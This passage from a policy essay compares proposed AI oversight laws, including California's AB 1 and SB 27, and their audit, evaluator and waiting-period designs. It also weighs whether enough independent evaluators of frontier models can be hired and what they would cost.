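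Lifland and colleagues worry most that the bill's limits exempt models below 10²⁵ operations. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below this threshold may already outperform a larger one that is a few months old. A developer could therefore do its research with small, new models and never wait. It could also buy some of its research from start-ups, which could use the developer's newest model without a delay. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also fear that the bill comes too late, because one of them expects AI to surpass human AI researchers by about May 2027, a month after the limits would begin.

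Those are unusually early forecasts, and a legislature that doubted them might see little reason to ration research. Even some people who like AB 1 hesitate over SB 27. Mowshowitz, who endorses both, quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about using a percentage of computing power as the measure. Mowshowitz says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly. SB 27 looks moderate next to SB 11, a bill from the same day that would impose a complete moratorium.

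| Design | Who chooses the checker | Standard | May the developer proceed during the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The act and the developer's own framework | Yes |
| Voluntary verification in California | The developer | The verifier's | Yes |
| AB 1 risk assessment | Nobody; the developer does it | Catastrophic risk, including recursive self-improvement | Not until it has finished its own assessment |
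| AB 1 embedded evaluator | The state | The requirements of the act | Yes |
| AB 1 emergency order | The Office of Emergency Services decides | A critical safety incident | Yes, until an order arrives |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The federal government decides | Imminent harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage | Yes, until the government proves its case |
| SB 27 waiting period | No check is necessary | Time since the last change to the weights | It may sell the model but not use it for frontier research |

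### Are there enough assessors?

All of these designs except the waiting period need people who can judge a frontier model and do not work for its developer, and there are few such people. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves. The six companies in the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December, so they will be recruiting from the same small group.

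The work would not require many people, however. If California assigned six evaluators to each of twelve developers, it would need 72. At $400,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost about $29 million, nearly twice the budget of the federal testing centre, CAISI. Anthropic earns that much in about four hours. The state could recover the cost from the developers through fees.

Finding 72 suitable people is harder than paying them. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked at a developer or hope to, and a developer can offer them far more than a government salary. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, for example, have left for Anthropic and OpenAI. Barring assessors from joining a developer for a year or two after assessing it would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also shrink the pool of people willing to do the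 work.

One answer is to start with government evaluators and bring in private firms once there are agreed tests for them to apply. Government staff have no client to please and can see classified information about weapons. They can also review a developer's secrets without going on to consult for a competitor the next year. Britain took this approach in 2023, when it gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and it recruited experienced researchers from the leading companies. Sexton's proposal for a much larger CAISI would fund more such staff at the federal level. AB 1 includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ similar staff for the state.

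Good evaluators also need enough time for testing and officials who will consider their findings. The British institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before release, and the Commerce Secretary shut off Fable even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's own researchers rated its safeguards highly. Hiring more evaluators would not have changed either outcome under a law that did not specify how long developers must give them or what officials must do with their findings.

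A shortage of assessors is a stronger objection to checking every model than to checking a few. A state could assign its first evaluators to the four or five developers that spend the most. At first, it could limit them to questions with firm answers, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether its monitoring works. False attestations are also easiest to prove on these questions. Pre-approval would need the same people sooner, because every developer in the queue has to wait when an approval office has too few examiners.
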